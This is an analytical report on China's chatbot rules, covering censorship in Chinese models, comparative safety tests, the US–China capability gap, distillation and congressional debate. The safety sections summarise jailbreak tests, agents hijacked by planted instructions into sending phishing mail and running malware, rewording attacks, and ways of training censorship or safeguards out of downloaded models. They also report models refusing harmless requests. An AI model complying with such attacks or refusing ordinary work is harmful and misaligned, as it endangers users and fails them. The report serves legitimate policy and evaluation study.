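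The Chinese models did better than the foreign ones on average, especially on the constitution and socialist values, but the two groups scored similarly on commercial violations. A cautious model can score well on such a test by refusing to answer, and in one part of the study the foreign models refused 89 percent of the questions. They might well exceed the official standard's limit on refusing acceptable questions. But the results suggest that a careful American company already does much of what Chinese regulators test for, and the additional work is mostly ideological.

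### Dangerous requests

CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, and then made openly malicious requests. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also tested whether agents would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in material they read, instead of the user's instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

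The American government has an interest in such results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced them by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to look at other tests, and some have found similar weaknesses. On *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale gave harmful answers 11.67 percent of the time even without a jailbreak, while Anthropic's Claude models almost never did. Liu and colleagues used an automated search that reworded requests for help with political abuses. In preliminary results, it got answers to 74.5 percent of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. It was much less successful against Claude and Gemini.

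Newer Chinese models have better safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak, and that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. However, it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. These results are fairly favourable to Z.ai, so CAISI doesn't seem to be reporting only bad news about Chinese models.

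CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the American models under different conditions, so the results are not fully comparable. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models with their companies' safeguards switched on, including separate filters for dangerous subjects. GLM-5.2 might refuse more requests on Z.ai's own service. The downloaded version matters most for assessing the risk of misuse, because criminals can use it. Judging how strictly China controls chatbots would also require results from the hosted service, which is what the filing covers.

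Soon afterwards CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or attack a simulated company network. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so this evaluation doesn't show how often those models would have refused with all their safeguards on.

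Chinese rules barely cover such risks, so these results don't mean that the Chinese models broke them. Chinese models can be more robust than foreign ones on questions that Chinese regulators care about. When Cui and colleagues added text pressing models to answer, the Chinese models' compliance with China's content rules fell from 97 to 91 percent, while the foreign models' compliance fell from 89 to 61 percent. This attack was much weaker than the one Liu and colleagues used, which could make up to 64 attempts at each request.

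Censorship can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that won't discuss Xinjiang at all will also refuse to write propaganda about it. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured whether models would help with disinformation campaigns, and Chinese models helped less often than most Western ones. The researchers then tried the models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests, and concluded that part of the two Chinese laboratories' apparent caution was political censorship.

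### The layers of control

Developers can control a chatbot's output at three stages. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and a downloaded copy keeps only the controls from some of those stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes unwanted material before training | The gaps remain, though further training can fill them |
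| Training of the model's behaviour | Teaches the model to refuse or to give approved answers | The behaviour remains, but others can try to train it away |
| Filters on the hosted service | Uses separate software to block questions or delete answers | The filters are gone |

The standard strictly limits unhealthy training data, but filtering seems to have left a good deal of it in place, including forbidden facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Qwen3 models often made false statements about subjects such as Falun Gong and Tiananmen but occasionally answered correctly, so they must have learned the facts. Frank found that GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of his sensitive questions accurately in English but refused to discuss some of the same subjects in Chinese.

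Censored data can also affect models that no Chinese regulator oversees. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* study of Chinese state media in training data. The study suggested that China's control of information may influence American models, though there was no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found some bias in every model it tested. This bias results from China's decades of control over the internet, so it is weak evidence of how strict its AI rules are.

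Most of the censorship inside the models seems to come from the second stage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5 before and after Alibaba trained it to behave as an assistant. After the researchers adjusted the earlier version to match the later one on ordinary prompts, the two still differed sharply on subjects sensitive in China. They found no such difference in Meta's Llama 2. The comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended the effect.

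*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored but American models answered. The censorship remained when people ran R1 on their own computers. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and recited that Taiwan had always been part of China.

The third layer is easiest to see when it interrupts a conversation. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot would sometimes suggest changing the topic and then erase the whole exchange. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some questions about Taiwan produced an error message from Qwen3 Max, apparently because a filter blocked them before they reached the model. Tests of downloaded models miss this layer, so they understate how much censorship a user in China encounters.

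People who download a model can also try to remove its censorship. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored subjects, and Naseh and colleagues found that the resulting model answered all 10,000 of their questions, though not always accurately. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a compressed copy of one of Perplexity's models again refused to discuss Tiananmen Square. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line.

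Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, often does not transfer the censorship. Six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3 percent of the questions that R1 censored. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the American company CTGT got a similar result when it distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The original model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that there was.

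Safety training is just as vulnerable, as both CAISI and China's own safety framework warn. Even if China required developers to train models to refuse requests about biological weapons, the rule would have limited effect on a model that anyone could download and alter.

### The cost to general ability

The direct evidence suggests that training a model to censor does little harm to its performance. This weakens the second step of the reply, which assumes that the rules burden Chinese developers, perhaps by making their products worse.

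Naseh and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan added. With all 30, the model gave censored answers to 95.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan. The researchers also compared its scores on three mathematics and science tests.

| Test | No censored examples | 30 censored examples |
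|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| MATH 500 (mathematics) | 84.6% | 81.2% |

Two scores rose and one fell. The rise on AIME was one more correct answer out of 30. The fall on MATH 500 could be real, since every version trained with censored examples scored 1.8 to 4.6 points lower than the version without them. But a single censored example lowered the score by 3.6 points, slightly more than 30 examples did. One answer about Taiwan seems unlikely to make a model worse at math, so much of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

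Adding more censored examples had the side effect of making the model skip its reasoning more often on unrelated science questions. R1 can do something similar when only part of a question is sensitive, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

Removing censorship, the reverse of this experiment, doesn't seem to change ability much either. Perplexity's retrained R1 performed as well as the original on standard benchmarks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes another group that removed the parameters most associated with censorship and largely preserved the model's scores. If censorship had seriously damaged R1's reasoning, removing it might have led to some improvement, although the damage could also be permanent.

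These experiments leave out some possible burdens on developers and users. None compared large models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, so they can't show what a developer loses by discarding material. They also don't measure how long engineers spend on keyword lists and tests. Mathematics benchmarks don't measure the annoyance of a chatbot that refuses harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

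Even so, the evidence weakens the 2023 version of the reply, which depended on the claim that the rules hold China back. A developer can apparently train a model to avoid forbidden subjects without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, science and programming, the skills that matter most in the race.

### Legal compliance and company choice

It is difficult to tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from the law. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less often than the three later ones, as one would expect if the Measures had caused the refusals. But ChatGLM is only one model, and it also came from a university background. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

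More direct evidence comes from the regulator, the CAC. During its 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it reported that companies including 360, a Chinese security firm, had improved their models' ability to block politically sensitive and pornographic material. At least in those cases, companies changed their systems while officials were pressing them to.

Companies also go further than the rules clearly require. The Interim Measures don't specifically address developers that only publish a model's parameters, yet DeepSeek published R1 with the censorship built in. It affects even users who ask in English from other countries. DeepSeek may have found it easier to maintain one model for every market, and it may also have worried that a foreign user would publish an embarrassing answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers who are unsure what regulators will tolerate may refuse too much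 to be safe. In that case the law would be responsible for the censorship, but a reader couldn't predict the extent of the censorship from the law's text.

Developers in other countries restrict their models too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used six languages to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They found some censorship in all three groups, mostly aimed at the developer's domestic audience. A company may avoid a subject to keep from angering customers or investors, even if no official has asked it to.

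It is also unclear whether regulation explains differences in safety. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models developed under the same national rules, and the official standard sets no pass mark for this. Z.ai may have wanted to reassure business customers, or its engineers may have learned from published attacks.

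## Whether the rules slowed Chinese AI

Training a model to avoid forbidden subjects seems to reduce its ability only slightly, but the rules could have slowed Chinese developers in other ways, such as by delaying launches, taking up engineers' time or discouraging companies from building chatbots. China has come much closer to the United States since the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, though not steadily. This suggests that these effects were not large, but China also had several advantages unrelated to regulation.

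### The capability gap since 2023

China was behind before it had any rules written for chatbots. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from June 2023, Ding estimated that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thought the reason was mostly commercial, because OpenAI and DeepMind were free to experiment while the laboratories at Alibaba and Tencent had to meet targets for making money.

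In 2023 the leading Chinese models were also nearly 20 percentage points behind the best American one on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, according to Scientific American. The Next Web (2026) gives gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points across major benchmarks and dates them to May 2023. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index dates the same figures to the end of 2023, which would mean Chinese models were still far behind four months after the Measures took effect.

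DeepSeek then released two models, V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, which reasons through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025. Sheehan dates V3 to early 2025 and attributes the fall in American technology shares to it, but the fall came after R1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the temporary loss in value at over a trillion dollars.

The same report tracks scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In February 2025 R1 scored 1,400 and the best American model 1,405. By March 2026 the best American model led by 39 points, with 1,503 against 1,464 for a ByteDance model. Stanford HAI describes these leads as 0.4 and 2.7 percent and concludes that the gap has "effectively closed".

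Those percentages don't mean much, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Converting the points into votes is more useful. A 5-point lead means people would prefer the American model in about 51 of every 100 comparisons, and a 39-point lead means about 56. The American lead grew over that year, but most users would hardly have noticed.

The difference is much larger on hard tasks. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April. The model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics and on most science questions. But it scored 44 percent on a private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, and 32 percent on a set of hacking problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

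Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reports a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ahmed (2026) makes the most pessimistic forecast for China in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

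| Date | How far China was behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months, for the best open-weight models from any country | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | 8 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI |
| April 2026 | 3 to 6 months, for the same model | DeepSeek, quoted by CFR |
| Early 2026 | 15 percent | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily |
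| May 2026 | 9 percent | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily |
| October 2026 | 3 percent | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily |
| October 2026 | 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index | 박 |
| November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months | Ahmed |

Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests aren't public, so developers had less chance to prepare for them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap while CAISI's tests show a growing one. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

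Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, divided opinion in the same way. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 outscored Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results.

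K3 was much weaker than the best American models at hacking. When UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 known flaws in browser software, the best American models gained the most serious kind of control over the target 20 times on average, and K3 never did. The American lead may be shrinking here too, since 박 reports that by October a DeepSeek model ranked second in a cybersecurity evaluation.

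The American lead probably grew between early 2025 and the spring of 2026. Arena, CAISI and Sheehan all support this, and Sheehan cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as an example. CFR suggests that the gap may keep widening because American companies use AI to speed up developing their next models. Chinese developers have since regained ground on public benchmarks, but it isn't clear how much they have regained on the hardest tasks.

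How much China caught up also depends on how far behind it started. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University quoted in China Daily, says that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. Epoch AI has not measured a gap of more than 14 months since 2023. By Zhang's estimate, the gap shrank by roughly 90%, but on Epoch AI's figures it may only have halved.

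### Launch delays and abandoned chatbots

The rules most clearly slowed Chinese AI in 2023, when companies waited months for approval and some gave up on chatbots. Baidu, for example, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Regulation can't explain all of that delay. Ding said in June that Ernie Bot didn't measure up to ChatGPT on many benchmarks, so Baidu also had work to do on the chatbot itself.

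Ding also predicted the move away from chatbots. He thought companies would need a second layer of censorship to check a model's answers, which he called "a huge burden", and that they might build products for businesses instead. Such products have no "public opinion properties", so they don't need to be filed. Sheehan's account of companies turning to industrial uses suggests Ding was right.

But companies had other reasons to make that move. The Chinese government wants AI in factories, and local governments pay for it. According to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an article in American Affairs, Hangzhou pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and five times as much for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. A start-up that gave up its chatbot in 2023 may also have doubted that it could compete with Baidu and Alibaba.

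The rules probably cost small consumer companies the most relative to their size. A developer needs roughly the same bank of test questions whether it has ten thousand users or a hundred million. Alibaba can spread that expense over a huge business and has dealt with internet regulators for years, while a start-up with one product may have no income until officials approve it. According to the American Affairs article, Chinese standards can leave smaller developers with months of paperwork and delays.

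A small company can now avoid much of this through app registration. That was less of an option in 2023, when there were few filed models to build on. The rules therefore probably did the most harm to start-ups that wanted to train their own model and offer it to the public in the first year or so after the rules took effect.

DeepSeek was in a much better position. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes how it grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. It therefore didn't need a popular chatbot to pay for its research, and the rules allowed it to train models without asking for permission. DeepSeek did more than any other company to change opinions about Chinese AI, and it may have been one of the companies the rules affected least. Its success is good evidence that a research laboratory can do well under these rules, but it doesn't show that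 consumer start-ups can.

Most of the harms that observers describe are product delays. These can still slow research indirectly, because the company earns less money for chips and learns less from its users. That effect was probably small for laboratories inside a large company or with a rich owner.

### Other causes of the catch-up

The rules may have slowed Chinese AI even though China caught up after they came in. Suppose the gap fell from 14 months to 7, but would have fallen to 5 without the rules. The rules would then have set China back two months, but the published figures would show only the fall to 7. The gap also depends on American progress, so it would narrow if American developers had a slow year, even if nothing changed in China.

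The rules also seem to have become less burdensome over the period. A better study would compare Chinese companies that offer chatbots to the public with similar companies that the Interim Measures exempt because they sell only to businesses or abroad. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because companies choose their customers partly with the rules in mind.

In March 2026, Meta's best model scored 1,335 on Arena, behind the best models from China's DeepSeek (1,424) and France's Mistral (1,416). Meta is an American company with enormous resources, and it doesn't have to file anything before releasing a model. It had released few competitive models in the previous year, so this is hardly a fair test of regulation, but it suggests that the quality of a company's research can easily outweigh the burden of China's release rules.

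Limited access to chips has almost certainly held China back more than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race*, a 2026 article in Foreign Affairs.

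China can't yet make up for the shortage of AI computing capacity itself. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Feith, who served in the State Department during the first Trump administration and later on the National Security Council, was arguing for tighter export controls. But he also pointed out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly about the shortage.

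Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee). Shortages of chips and capital could explain all of China's remaining lag, even if regulation contributed nothing.

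They can't explain why China caught up, though. Chan says Chinese laboratories did so by making their models more efficient, smuggling chips, using computing power overseas and training on the answers of American models. To save computing power, they rely heavily on designs that use only part of a model for each word. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

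Chinese chips are also becoming more useful. They made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June 2026, LongCat was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though popularity there partly reflects low prices and is an imperfect measure of quality.

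Sheehan and Chan both consider talent important. Sheehan writes that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and Chan writes that Chinese researchers made up as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2022. More Chinese researchers may now be staying in China. The Next Web reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

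The Chinese state also subsidizes AI developers. It has set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) national AI fund, and many cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power to train a model. The American Affairs article puts a standard voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. For a small developer, a voucher could well exceed the cost of preparing for a filing.

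China's experience is harder to apply to the United States because the United States has no national voucher scheme for AI start-ups. An American company that had to meet Chinese-style rules would pay the compliance costs without the subsidy.

The number of competitors also matters. Gul lists more than a dozen Chinese companies with their own model families, while only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google really compete for the American lead. If Chinese officials hold up one developer for three months, several others can take its place near the top. A similar delay at one of the three American companies would set the United States back more. But having many developers helps less when a rule delays all of them equally.

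### Distillation

The most disputed cause of Chinese companies' progress is the distillation of American models. If they caught up mainly that way, their progress is weak evidence of how well an industry can innovate under strict rules.

The American accusations grew more specific during 2026. In April the White House warned that China was distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (DW, *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*, 2026). On 8 September three American security agencies made the same accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the practice as part of a wider effort to get round the shortage of computing power.

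China has defended itself in two ways that don't fit together very well. Its government rejected the accusations as baseless and called the American threats of sanctions "technological bullying". But Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique", and Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended it in similar terms in talks that July. The second defence seems stronger, because developers everywhere use distillation and it isn't in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

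People who agree that distillation happens still disagree about how much it explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Chan thinks the distillation campaigns are serious but can improve a model only to a limited extent, and he points to original research that American scientists recognise. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, told DW that Kimi K3 was largely the result of talent, infrastructure and resources. She also compared distillation to teaching students to pass a test, which could explain why some Chinese models do better on well-known benchmarks than on private ones.

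Distillation is probably an important cause, but not a sufficient one. A company with poor engineers and few chips couldn't have built DeepSeek V4 by training on ChatGPT's answers.

The more Chinese companies depend on distillation, the less a short delay to American releases would help them. They can't easily copy a model they can't use, so if the United States held back a new model for thirty days of testing, they would usually have to wait as well. This is a modest argument for American testing before release. But Chinese laboratories can also do original work, so China could still overtake a country that stopped improving its models.

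### The claim that China's rules are looser

Some prominent people say that China regulates AI less strictly than the United States. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". The newspaper reported that he cited China's lower energy costs and looser regulation, and complained that American states could produce fifty new sets of rules. Soon afterwards he softened the forecast, saying that China was nanoseconds behind and that America needed to win by racing ahead.

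Huang is right about electricity and construction. The American Affairs article argues that the United States regulates software lightly but makes it hard to build power stations, transmission lines and data centres, and that China does almost the reverse. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and over four years it built as much capacity as the entire American grid has. A data centre operator could reasonably call China the less regulated country.

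He is wrong if he means rules for chatbots, since no American state requires a company to test thousands of answers and wait for officials' approval before releasing a chatbot to the public. He has a better case on frontier risk, since California had passed SB 53 a few weeks before he spoke. But that law mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so it is an implausible reason for losing the race.

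Huang also has an obvious interest in the view that something other than chips will decide the race, because his company sells chips and American export controls keep it from selling its best ones in China. The figures on computing power suggest that chips matter a great deal, and cheap electricity is of limited use to a developer that can't get enough chips.

His remark shows why "regulation" is too broad a word for this argument. If permits for power lines slow American AI, Congress could speed up those permits and still require safety tests.

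### What the catch-up proves

China's catch-up weakens the 2023 version of the reply, which held that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind because China's rules were seriously slowing Chinese developers. Even if the rules did slow them, Chinese developers reached near parity on some measures within eighteen months. The American lead later grew, but Chinese officials seem to have been applying the rules more gently during that time, and computing power and money explain the growth better. Toner, Xiao and Ding had a stronger argument when they pointed to China's dependence on American chips.

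Sheehan's version of the argument is stronger. China required extensive testing before release, and its companies still built models that compete with the best in the world. This challenges the claim that such rules must cripple an AI industry. Sheehan also says that the United States shouldn't simply copy China.

But his example can't show that the rules did no harm. Besides the delays of 2023, the country may have lost an unknown number of products. The rules probably held back the most capable models much less. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, and shortages of chips and money must account for a good part of that gap. A reasonable guess is that the rules account for between a few weeks and two months of it. Most industries could tolerate that delay, but someone who thinks a two-month lead could decide who dominates the world would still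 object.

Another problem with using China's experience to defend American rules on frontier models is that the Chinese rules mainly delay releases, and a delay before release affects progress very differently from a delay before training. If a laboratory needs four months to develop each model and starts the next as soon as it has finished, it can still complete a model every four months when each release is delayed, but not when the start of each training run is delayed.

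| Rule | First model reaches the public | Sixth model reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 4 | Month 24 |
| Two-month review before each release | Month 6 | Month 26 |
| Two-month wait for approval before each training run | Month 6 | Month 36 |

If a two-month review comes before release, the laboratory can keep working while officials test its last model, so it is never more than two months late. If the review comes before each training run, the delays add up, and the laboratory is a year behind by the sixth model. The example slightly overstates the effect of training rules, because a sensible regulator would let the laboratory apply early and prepare while it waited. It also understates the effect of release rules by leaving out lost income, but correcting for both would not remove the difference.

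The difference between restricting a model's release and restricting its training matters more now that companies use their own models to develop the next ones. A company waiting for permission to release a model can still use it for research. If the law stopped the company from training the model, it would lose that help too. China has never tried a rule of this kind, so its record since 2023 can't be used to estimate how much one would slow AI development.

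## How the argument fared in Congress

Since 2023, the objection that regulating AI could make the United States lose the race to China has come up often in hearings, speeches and press conferences. The reply that China regulates AI more strictly has come up only occasionally, usually from people who already wanted American rules. The reply seems well suited to members of Congress who say they are worried about losing to China, and an American law on frontier models would need their votes.

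### Chinese rules as a reason to hurry

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, argued that Congress should hurry because China had started writing AI rules before the United States. The worry behind the argument is that other countries may copy whichever government writes workable rules first.

In the reply, Chinese rules matter because they burden Chinese companies, or because those companies have done well in spite of them. Schumer and Warner instead saw having rules as an advantage that China was about to gain. Their strictness hardly mattered, because the problem for Washington was how many other countries might copy them.

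The argument also did little to persuade colleagues who thought that rules slow companies down. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pressed the race objection that same year. A senator who agreed with him could accept everything Schumer said about China's head start in regulation and still see no reason for the United States to catch up.

### Toner's answer to Hawley

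Senators heard the reply from Helen Toner on 17 September 2024, when she testified to a Judiciary subcommittee. She had co-written the 2023 Foreign Affairs essay and had since left OpenAI's board. According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told her that witnesses had been raising "the China point" for a year and a half, usually to argue that Congress should do "little to nothing". He asked her to explain why that was wrong.

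Toner said that competition with China was very important but that people used it as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said the Chinese were "regulating their sector pretty heavily" while scrambling to keep up with the United States and struggling with a weak economy and limited access to chips. She also argued that regulation needn't slow innovation. Surveys had found that people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI, so light rules that made consumers more trusting might even help the industry.

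The first argument condenses the 2023 version of the reply. It weakened four months later, when DeepSeek released R1 and "scrambling to keep up" sounded much less reassuring. The second doesn't depend on China, but Toner's evidence for it was thin, because the surveys showed that people distrusted AI but not that regulation would change their minds.

She was defending fairly modest measures: transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, clearer liability, more research on testing and safety, and more technical experts in government. None would have made a company wait for permission, so they would have been lighter than China's filing requirement for generative AI.

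The subcommittee's leaders, Hawley and the chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, had drafted a stricter framework that included licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. China requires something close to a licence for public chatbots but not for development, so senators couldn't use its experience to judge how much of a burden that part of the framework would be.

Nobody challenged Toner's answer at the time. Hawley had invited it, and the next four senators asked about other things, such as the Manhattan Project, what a licence would achieve and deepfakes of election candidates. The exchange therefore doesn't show how the answer would hold up against someone who believed the race objection.

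### The May 2025 hearing

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Republicans had put it in President Trump's tax and spending bill. A week after the vote, on 21 May, one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership.

According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, the chair, Gus Bilirakis of Florida, opened by warning that heavy-handed rules could stop the next great American company from succeeding and hand leadership in AI to China, which was "close on our heels". He also worried about losing the race to write the "global AI rule book". Schumer had raised a similar concern two years earlier but drew the opposite conclusion about how much to regulate.

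Republicans used Europe as their example of overregulation. John Joyce of Pennsylvania called the EU's AI Act "a stark example of regulation going too far". Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the subcommittee, "we should not be like Europe". No member of either party mentioned China's AI rules in an opening statement. A listener who heard that regulation had held Europe back and that China was close behind America could easily have assumed that China didn't regulate AI.

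The Democrats didn't correct that impression in their opening statements. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois talked about scams. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts talked about privacy and whistleblowers, and called the moratorium a giveaway to the technology industry. Kim Schrier of Washington, reading a statement for the committee's senior Democrat, mentioned competition with China only to say that the Trump administration was cutting measures that helped American companies compete.

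Trahan agreed with Republicans that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, said he would love it to last months instead of years. A year later the two wrote a bill together.

### Murphy's essay and Paris speech

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, made the argument directly in June 2025, while the Senate was considering the moratorium. In an essay quoted in a release from his office, he wrote that the race objection "assumes, wrongly, that the Chinese will put no constraints" on their own models. He said China was being "relatively careful" and had produced some of the world's earliest AI regulations between 2021 and 2023. He concluded that regulation and innovation "can, and do, co-exist", since China had also produced a model as good as DeepSeek's.

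Sheehan made much the same argument a year later. In September 2024 Toner told senators that Chinese AI was heavily regulated and behind, but nine months later Murphy wrote that it was regulated and at the cutting edge. Both took this as support for American rules, so a sceptical colleague might have asked whether any news from China would count against their position.

Murphy overstated one point, which was that China had been "actively building towards a national AI law". China still has no such law.

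He also argued separately that China would benefit if America failed to regulate. He expected AI to destroy jobs on a huge scale and warned that the country would "rot from the inside out", leaving China free to overtake it. This reverses the race objection without relying on Chinese law being strict. But it depends on unregulated AI doing enormous damage in the United States, and a colleague who doubted that would have no reason to accept the rest.

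Murphy said similar things that year at the Paris Institute of Political Studies, in a speech that his office summarised in *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*. He said China was probably hoping that Americans and Europeans would serve as "guinea pigs for the AI revolution", but he conceded that China's regulation had been "lighter than the EU". The concession doesn't weaken the reply, which compares China with the United States, though it might have surprised a senator who had heard only that China regulates AI strictly.

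His examples in Paris were uneven. He implied that Beijing was more careful than Washington about fake video and audio, which was fair, given China's rules on deepfakes. He also mentioned "robot friends", but China didn't yet have its rules on AI companions. He said Beijing was more thoughtful about controlling job losses, but China's main AI regulations don't address them.

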